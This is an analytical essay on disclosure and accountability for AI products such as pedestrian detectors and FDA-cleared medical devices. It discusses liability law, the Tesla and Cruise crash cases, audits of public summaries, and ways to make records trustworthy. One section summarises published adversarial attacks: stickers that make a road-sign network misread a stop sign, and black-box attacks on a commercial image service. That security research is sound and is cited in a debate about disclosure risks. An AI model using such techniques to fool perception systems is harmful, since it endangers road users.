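An injured person needs evidence more than an explanation, and the manufacturer usually has most of it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to correct this imbalance. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Anyone who is injured can claim, including pedestrians and others who neither bought nor used the product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

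Suppose a car with the pedestrian detector, sold in January 2027, hits a child the following year. The child's parents would first give the court enough facts to make their claim plausible, perhaps a passer-by's video of the car failing to slow down. The court could then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. That evidence might include the camera images, the detection scores, the software version and the detector's test results for children.

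The court must presume that the car was defective if any of the following is true:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The parents show that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.

A further rule covers complicated products. Even after disclosure, the parents may find it excessively difficult to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. If they can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, and it can presume the causal link on the same basis. Under the directive's preamble, claimants need not explain the AI system's particular characteristics to rely on this rule. The maker can try to rebut any of the presumptions, for instance by showing that the child ran out so close to the car that no detector could have prevented the collision.

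The directive also makes earlier records more valuable. A maker can answer a claim if it has complete logs and clear records linking hazards to tests, but may be unable to rebut a presumption if its records are poor. The new rules will apply to cars on the road only gradually, because products already on sale before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which has no disclosure rule, and the average car in the EU is more than 12 years old.

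### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American case shows how much can depend on one file. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside the Tahoe and had no connection with the Tesla or its driver.

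McGee, the driver, settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and because Autopilot requires the driver to pay attention. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

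To argue about the design, the plaintiffs needed to know what the car's computer had detected. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla maintained for years that it could not find this data. The plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered it from the damaged car's computer. Tesla later found the copy on its servers. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the system had detected obstacles ahead but had not braked or warned the driver in time. Tesla denied hiding anything and said it had made an honest mistake.

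On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla's total was about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The recovered file let the plaintiffs test Tesla's account against the car's own record. The jury also heard much other evidence, including McGee's own testimony, so nobody can say that the file decided the case. The case also shows a weakness in any disclosure rule, including the European one. A court can penalise a company for withholding a file only if it believes that the company has the file. These plaintiffs could prove that Tesla had the file only because the car's computer had survived and they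 had found someone able to read it.

### Who can use technical information

Critics of public disclosure object that hardly anyone can use it. Few patients would understand a table of confidence intervals, and few pedestrians would read a safety case. Publishing large numbers of documents can leave people no better informed while allowing a company to claim that it warned them. The focus groups partly support this objection. Participants asked for plain language and for someone to hold responsible, and were less interested in technical detail. The Court of Justice made a similar point when it found that disclosing a formula alone was not enough.

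Defenders of disclosure reply that most people benefit from technical information through others who can read it. The lawyers for Benavides's family found a specialist to decode the car's memory. Journalists at STAT reported that the sepsis model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. A patient group could compare devices for its members, as consumer magazines do with cars. The Product Liability Directive also lets a court require a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form.

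Such readers also make mistakes, as Rudin believes ProPublica's journalists did when they analysed COMPAS. But Rudin could challenge their analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and method. If a regulator makes an error in a confidential file, there may be nobody else who can read the file and catch it.

The objection is right that a short notice and a real alternative help a patient in a clinic more than a datasheet does, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the datasheet from everyone else. Relying on lawyers and journalists also has a limit, because they choose their cases. A death with a possible nine-figure award attracts both, but a patient whose AI-assisted diagnosis came two weeks late, with no lasting harm, will probably attract neither. That patient needs an easy way to raise a concern with somebody who has to listen, which is what HSSIB asks for.

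## The case for limiting disclosure

Lawyers, journalists and patient groups can use a manufacturer's technical records, but so can its competitors and anyone who wants to attack the system. Companies, trade associations and some scholars therefore argue that disclosing more does not always make a system safer. Most of their arguments apply to publishing the records but not to giving them to the regulator, though the complaint about cost applies to both.

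### Trade secrets and the cost of good data

Good safety data is expensive. If the maker of the FDA's hypothetical heart device had to commission ultrasound scans for its 25,000 test patients at $200 each, the scans would cost $5 million, and a competitor that obtained the data could avoid that expense. Even a description of the data helps competitors. A datasheet that lists the hospitals, the mix of patients and the labelling rules shows them how to build a similar dataset without paying for the failed attempts that came before it. Companies that have to publish their methods therefore have less reason to develop good ones.

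The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, warned that describing data sources can reveal "know-how or other trade secrets" and that requiring such descriptions "could have a chilling effect". NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, quotes this warning.

The argument for limiting disclosure is much stronger for methods than for results. In draft guidance, the FDA asks for a description detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model, and publishing that would reveal the design. A competitor couldn't learn how to build a better detector from its miss rate for children at night, though publishing that rate may embarrass the maker.

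### The people in the training data

A collection of street images shows people at a particular place and time, and few of them agreed to be in it. Removing names from data may not protect the people in it. In 2019 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that face-recognition software had matched photographs of 70 of 84 volunteers to their unnamed brain scans, because the scans also captured the shape of the face. Publishing a trained model can expose people too. A network's predictions are often more confident on examples it trained on, so an outsider who already has a patient's scan may be able to tell whether it was in the training data.

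Privacy also conflicts with the detailed breakdowns that reviewers want. If a table lists one wheelchair user, at night, in a named village, the neighbours will know who it is. Developers can merge small groups or report "fewer than ten", but these are the groups on which they have tested the detector least. Blurring faces before releasing the images makes them differ from what the car's camera records. Privacy is therefore a strong reason not to publish the images, but a weaker reason to withhold all the counts.

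### What an attacker could learn

The law firm DLA Piper told the NTIA that greater transparency makes a model easier for hostile people to manipulate. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate which small changes to an image will most alter the network's output. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues did this with a network that reads road signs. They designed black and white stickers for a stop sign and filmed the sign from a moving car. The network read it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. Someone with a copy of the pedestrian detector might design a poster that makes passing cars brake when no one is in the road.

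Secrecy is only a partial defence. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked a commercial image service without seeing its network. They sent it images, trained their own network to imitate its answers, and then altered images to fool that network. The service misclassified 84% of the altered images.

Publishing test results helps an attacker far less than publishing the network, but a known weakness is still dangerous until the maker fixes it. People who find flaws in ordinary software commonly tell the maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. If SMIRK's difficulty with the construction worker turned up in a real car, that delay would give the maker time to retrain the network, but it would also leave road crews unwarned for three months.

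### What engineers would stop writing down

An engineer might write in a decision log, "We still have too few children at night, but the release date is fixed." Assurance transparency is meant to capture remarks like this, but a lawyer suing the company would also want to show this one to a jury. If engineers respond by making such remarks only in conversation, the regulator and the accident investigator won't see them either. Safety cases would suffer most, because they depend on engineers recording their doubts.

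Accident investigators already accept this argument. US law generally bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although the board publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body must keep confidential most of what hospital staff tell its investigators.

It is hard to estimate how much AI engineers would leave out, because nobody can count the remarks people decide not to write. Keeping a log from the public would not entirely remove the fear, since a court can still order the company to produce it. These protections also cover what people say after something has gone wrong, so they offer little support for withholding a test report.

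### Cost and delay

Records take time to write, and people may be worse off while they wait for a better system. In the FDA's example, the new heart device found 84% of cases and the older one 82%. If 50,000 people with the disease took the test each year, delaying the new device by a year would mean 1,000 more missed cases.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that poorly judged rules for generative devices could also discourage investment. It worried most about sharp boundaries between risk categories. If a small difference in how a company describes a device brings much heavier duties, the company may design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber wants duties that rise gradually with risk.

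The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls this year's changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" because they moved the deadlines without fixing the problem.

Delaying a new product does harm only if it is better than the existing one. A regulator needs the records to check whether it is, because a summary can overstate the advantage, as the summary for the FDA's hypothetical device did.

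### The American rule on source attributes

The American government has recently acted on the argument about cost. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software in which hospitals keep patient records. A rule it issued in January 2024 required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a healthcare blog, says these covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and known risks, its training data, its performance, and the plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from an association of health-records professionals, says the attributes were meant to help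 organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

ONC proposed to remove both duties in December 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives several reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes.
- ONC had found "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever looked at one.
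- It had once predicted that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, and now believed that such benefits were not appearing.
- The rule applied to developers of certified software but not to many other companies selling similar tools.
- An executive order of January 2025 told agencies to revise rules that held back American AI.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the attributes. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety, not bedside clinicians. ONC removed both duties anyway, in a final rule published on 28 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO, so the attributes are still compulsory in early December.

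The new rule is expected to cut compliance costs by $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). That figure includes more than the cost of the source attributes, because the rule also cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). In the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that cheaper certification will bring in new competitors and give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

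ONC's complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but its evidence that nobody used the attributes is weak. Hospitals had had access to the attributes for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, and a hospital that quietly rejected a tool after reading them would leave no public trace. The claim that clinicians had no time for them came from a letter by the developers' own association. However, the original rule relied on a forecast of large savings, and ONC knew of no research showing that it had produced any.

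Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to get it, but a small rural hospital may not. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

### Confidential crash reports

Car companies have cited trade secrets to keep parts of their crash reports private. NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets a company claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reported in March that Tesla had redacted every written account of its driverless-system crashes as "confidential business information". Waymo, Zoox and Aurora gave full descriptions. NHTSA accepted Tesla's redactions, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agency's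 confidentiality provisions allowed them.

The Washington Post had earlier sued for details that Tesla had redacted from crash reports. Tesla told the court in 2025 that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. They probably could, but passengers and regulators would want the same information for the same purpose.

Tesla later gave up the claim for its robotaxi reports. In May 2026 Electrek found that the company had refiled its older reports with the accounts included. The reports described 17 incidents in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of them. In one, the monitor asked for help, and the operator took over, sped up, and drove over the kerb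 into a metal fence.

Someone who read only the redacted reports could have blamed the automated system for both crashes and would have had no reason to ask how Tesla trained its remote operators. The redactions could therefore mislead people in Tesla's favour or against it. Waymo's experience also suggests that a company can publish such accounts and still run a large commercial service.

### Seeing a system without understanding it

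Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without having any power to change it. Inspecting the code also shows the system at only one moment, and it may change the next day. Nor does the code show the people who are part of the system. Someone could inspect every number in a driverless car's network and learn nothing about the remote operator who might crash it.

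Advocates of limiting disclosure also warn that too much information can hide what matters, whether or not the company intends it. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 200 randomly chosen pages of a 2,000-page safety file, and one page in the file contains a serious problem. The reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. If the company discloses another 2,000 harmless pages, the chance falls to one in twenty.

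Ananny and Crawford want people to hold the whole system to account, including its operators and owners, and they do not conclude that companies should keep secrets. Their argument supports choosing information for a particular reader who can act on it, but it gives a company no reason to refuse a specific question.

### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

Anthropic, an AI developer, told the NTIA that accountability requires companies to share sensitive details with "trusted, technically-proficient partners". Safety regulators already have several ways to arrange such sharing.

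The simplest way to limit disclosure is for the manufacturer to give the regulator the whole file and mark the parts it considers confidential. The regulator questions the manufacturer, makes its decision and publishes a summary. The FDA handles medical devices this way. This protects designs and patients' data, but outsiders can't check whether the summary is fair or whether the regulator acted on what it knew. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a Medicare pilot in which AI tools help decide whether to approve treatment. In the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong refusals, but did not tell the public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had to sue to obtain the records.

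If even copying the file is too risky, the regulator's specialists can inspect it in a secure setting. Aviation authorities do this for conventional software. The developer submits a few planning and summary documents and keeps the rest available on its premises. Inspectors visit at agreed stages, choose a requirement, and follow it through the code to the test results. An inspector of the pedestrian detector could also bring new images of children at night, run the network on a locked computer, and leave with only the scores. The network and its training data stay in the building, which protects them from competitors and attackers. But other experts can't repeat the inspection, and a company that knows the date of a visit can prepare for it.

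The manufacturer can instead hire an independent assessor. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies examine the technical documentation for higher-risk medical devices, audit the factory, and issue a certificate if satisfied. This gives the regulator expertise it may lack, while the details stay between the manufacturer and the assessor. However, the manufacturer chooses and pays the assessor, and the public sees little of the reasoning. For years, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body certified its quality system.

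A fourth option is for a third party to hold the data. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names, looks for urgent hazards, and puts the reports in a public database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protects people who report their mistakes and lets others learn from them, but the public can't use the reports to compare airlines.

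A similar body could collect the mileage that driverless taxi companies keep private and calculate their crash rates. But if it announced that a fleet with 10 known crashes had a rate of two per million miles, anyone could work out that the fleet had driven 5 million miles. To keep the mileage secret, it could publish only a broad result, such as whether the rate was clearly below that of human drivers.

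## Whether the records are complete and truthful

A regulator, an assessor or a neutral data holder can protect a manufacturer's records, but none of them can pass on a fact that the manufacturer never recorded or chose to leave out. If a pedestrian detector's public file gives no miss rate for children, an outsider cannot tell whether nobody measured it, the developer measured it but did not tell the regulator, or the regulator has the figure but has not published it. Most of the evidence on how common such gaps are comes from medicine, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorises.

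### What the FDA's public summaries contain

*Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* reports an early count by STAT of 161 AI products authorised between 2012 and 2020. The makers of only 73 products disclosed how much patient data they had used for validation. They broke the data down by gender for 13 of those 73 products and by race for seven.

Two larger audits followed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers those of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The table shows the share of summaries that gave each fact. Sensitivity is the share of people with a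 condition whom the device detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears.

| Fact | Lin and colleagues (to July 2023) | Almarie and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% | Not counted |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% | Not counted |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Specificity | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Racial or ethnic make-up of the people studied | 4.5% | 15.5% |

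Some omissions are reasonable. The FDA's list includes scanners that use AI to sharpen images, and sensitivity means little for a device that doesn't diagnose anything. A missing sample size is harder to excuse, because readers need it to tell how uncertain the other figures are. Among the summaries that reported a sample size, the median was 300.

Reporting has improved in one respect and worsened in another. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had reported results for separate groups of patients, compared with 2.5% of earlier devices. Over the same period, the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

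In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) audited 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for broader evidence of trustworthiness. They searched for words such as "bias" and "traceability", read each matching passage to see whether it contained real evidence, and scored the summaries on six principles. Only 43 summaries earned credit for traceability, which they could do by mentioning, for example, version control, logs or the origin of the data.

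Their published figure for traceability, 8.3%, overstates the industry's record because they calculated it from only 519 summaries, after setting aside 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Of all 1,105 summaries, 43 (3.9%) had evidence on traceability, 11.8% had evidence on fairness, such as results for subgroups, and about 65% had no evidence on any of the six principles. Among the 519, the share with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The share covering at least three principles did not measurably change.

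A hospital can't safely rely on a company's advertising to fill gaps in the records. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found significant discrepancies between the marketing of AI devices and their FDA summaries. Companies often released further marketing material only to buyers who asked for a demonstration or consultation.

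### European products and public model cards

Outsiders can learn even less about most European devices. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and for devices in Class III, the highest-risk class. Auditors of other devices have to rely on whatever companies and journals choose to publish.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored 14 medical AI products on what their makers had made public. The best earned 60.9% of the available points and the worst 6.4%. Public documents described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but they gave the source of the training data for only five, how people had labelled it for three, and what equipment had recorded it for two. Reviewers need to know the equipment to spot shortcuts that a product may have learned from the data.

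Peer-reviewed evidence is also patchy. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* reports that Van Leeuwen and colleagues found such evidence for only 36 of 100 AI products with a CE mark, which a device needs before a company can sell it in the EU. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* examined 26 products that analyse tissue samples and found published clinical validation for fewer than half. Under the older European rules, 24 of the 26 had reached the market in a category that did not require review by a notified body.

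Developers who publish model cards voluntarily also tend to skip the parts that matter most for safety. Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% on evaluation. These figures show what people write when nobody requires more. Few of the models relate to cars or hospitals, so the figures are weak evidence about the files of a regulated manufacturer.

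### What the regulator saw and the public did not

All these audits measure publication, but readers can easily mistake them for measures of testing. On its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) page, the FDA warned that a full submission often runs to thousands or even tens of thousands of pages, most of which never reach the summary. It added that manufacturers write most of the summaries and include what they consider important.

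In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) sorted 903 devices by whether the summary reported a clinical performance study. Their audit partly distinguishes tests that were not done from tests that were not reported. The recall rates in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Later recalled |
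|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 (55.9%) | 2.6% |
| Summary states that there was none | 218 (24.1%) | 7.8% |
| Summary does not say | 180 (19.9%) | 7.2% |

For about a quarter of the devices, then, the record clearly shows that no clinical study exists. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a clinical study. Only the last row shows a gap in the public record.

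The higher recall rate among devices without a reported study may be due to hardware rather than the lack of a study. Devices that include hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for pure software, and a scanner can fail in ways that a clinical study of its AI would never test.

Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, who have developed FDA-cleared devices, think outsiders often mistake secrecy for poor testing. Carey, in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, reports their view that nearly all AI devices for taking measurements from scans have probably been tested on clinical data, even where the summary doesn't mention any tests. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several sites not used in training. Their view is based on experience rather than a count, and they have a stake in the system. The preprint *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization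 of AI-enabled medical devices* also distinguishes secrecy from poor testing, but it relies partly on "unwritten rules" its authors learned as developers, which outsiders can't use to check a device.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 devices to registered trials. They found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial not linked there. They accept that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove weak oversight.

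Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest a modest fix, which is to require each manufacturer to state which patient groups, hospitals and types of equipment it had not assessed. A reader would then know that a blank meant "not tested". Diab and Lotter want compulsory checklists for the summaries and a third-party database of test results.

Outsiders can already request more information under the US Freedom of Information Act. The *CDRH FOIA* page of the FDA's medical devices centre explains that the agency notifies the manufacturer and then removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A manufacturer's general objection that everything is confidential is unlikely to succeed. Researchers could use these requests to find out how much testing the summaries omit, but they would still see only what the manufacturer had sent to the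 FDA.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A company can hold a complete record of an event and still give the regulator an incomplete account. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after some crashes. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the other driver fled.

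The car's cameras had recorded all of this. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that her legs stayed visible in footage from a side camera, although the software never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired, reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials the next morning. In several of those meetings, staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection. They had decided to show the video instead of describing what it showed, and nobody told the officials that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise gave journalists a shorter video that ended before the dragging. Its written crash report to NHTSA that day also left out the dragging, as did a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

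California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said its officials had seen only the first impact. They learned about the rest from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the taxi service, received it on 19 October.

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits |
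| June 2024 | Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement to avoid prosecution |

Cruise also recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior managers.

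Investigators differed about intent. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, interviewed 88 people and concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish deliberate deception. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Ten months later, in its agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The law firm's report was long and critical of Cruise, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about any inquiry a company commissions into its own honesty.

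Regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which had no learned component, on similarly incomplete information. MCAS, an automatic system, could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed it to move that part by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and up to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training said they did not. A regulator can therefore hold a crucial fact that the responsible official never sees. Pilots' manuals also left MCAS out. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion,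 mostly in compensation to airlines and families. A jury acquitted one of those pilots, and in 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the government's request.

### What makes a record more reliable

**Automatic logs.** Cruise's camera footage was a more truthful record of the crash than the company's written reports, and a more accurate one than its software's, which labelled the crash a side impact. Regulators therefore learn more from the raw recording than from the company's description or the system's labels. Jang's study of crash reports supports this, since the recorded points of contact showed far more cars hitting something than the written accounts did. But regulators depend on someone handing the recording over, and in *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla said for years that it couldn't find data that was on its servers.

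Logging a model's development is less proven than logging a crash. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for monitoring models and tracing where their data came from. Some tools automatically block the release of a model whose origins they can't verify. Many studies described designs or prototypes, and fewer tested the tools in realistic production.

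A program can reduce a whole dataset to a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. Suppose the maker of a pedestrian detector signs the hash of its 10,000 test images and files it with the regulator before the test. If an engineer later deletes the 100 night images that the detector got wrong, the hash of the remaining images won't match the one on file. Comparing hashes can also show whether the tested network is the one in the car.

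A digital signature can't show that the labels are right, or rule out that the developer ran the test privately first and then chose the images. It would also preserve the results of a rigged experiment without revealing the rigging. In 2023, for example, investigators found that the Japanese car maker Daihatsu had used timers to set off airbags in some crash tests, although the cars on sale relied on sensors.

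**Independent tests.** Outside testing helped expose the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found that one model produced 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory had recorded its measurements correctly, but they did not reflect the cars' emissions in normal use.

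Outside tests also catch honest error, which is probably much more common than deception. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for reading medical images. On outside data, 81% performed worse than on their developers' data, and 24% scored at least 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model fits this pattern. However, once a developer has seen the images used in an independent test, inspectors need new ones.

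**Penalties.** Cruise's three fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, but California suspended them partly because it considered the cars unsafe, so no one can tell how much of the punishment was for omitting facts. Under the EU's AI Act, a large company that gives authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

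The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine. If hiding a bad test result saves a company $10 million and only one such case in ten is discovered, the fine has to exceed $100 million before disclosing the result is cheaper. A regulator that rarely inspects would therefore need much larger fines than one that inspects often to deter companies equally well.

**Whistleblowers.** People inside a company can reveal information missing from its records. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the financial regulator. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so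 the reward may not explain the whole difference.

In the car industry, a whistleblower's report led to the discovery of Daihatsu's first rigged tests. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, lost his job after reporting that the company was mishandling engine defects. NHTSA paid him a reward of more than $24 million in 2021, five years after his report. Protection against dismissal would matter more than a reward to an engineer who depends on a salary and has doubts about a test set, because most such doubts never lead to a fine that could fund one.

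Of these methods, independent testing has the strongest evidence behind it. It can reveal that a model performs badly even if nobody admits it, but somebody has to read the developer's own records to find out whether the developer already knew.

### Comparing the regulator's file with the developer's

An audit could settle much of the uncertainty by comparing the public summary, the regulator's file and the developer's internal records for the same product. Auditors would choose products at random and visit the companies with little notice. They would check all test runs, including unreported ones, and the engineers' lists of known faults. For a pedestrian detector, they could establish whether anyone had measured the miss rate for children, whether the regulator had received the figure, and whether it was the same in all three records.

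The sample does not need to be huge. If auditors examined 100 devices and found that five regulatory files lacked an important result from the developer's records, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such files would be about 2% to 11%. If they found none, the true share would probably be below 3%. Either result would be better evidence about honesty than another count of blanks in the public summaries. The audit would still miss results that developers had deleted or never written down, so the auditors would also need to interview engineers and compare the records with the computers' logs.

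Regulators have some of the powers they need. Since February 2026, FDA inspectors have been able to read device makers' internal audit reports, which were previously off limits under the agency's rules. The AI Act will give European authorities access to the documentation and datasets of high-risk systems once its requirements for those systems apply.

Drug regulation offers a precedent. FDA inspectors visit hospitals that run clinical trials and compare the data in an application with the original patient records. In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), the journalist Charles Seife examined 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems. The problems included false information in 22 of the trials. Only three of the 78 journal articles from the 57 trials mentioned what the inspectors had found. Seife chose trials with known problems,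 so his figures don't measure how common falsification is. The cases show that inspectors can find it by going back to the original records, and that doctors may never hear about it unless the regulator publishes the result.

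## Whether reviewers can find the weak points in a safety case

An inspector who receives a complete and truthful file still has to judge whether its argument is sound. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions a safety case for an air traffic control system that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers do. Finding the argument, which safety engineers call "industrial archaeology", may take them so long that they end up checking the document's presentation and never test its reasoning.

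### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence about a year earlier. The safety case listed a fire in that part of the aircraft as a hazard but wrongly rated it improbable.

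Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

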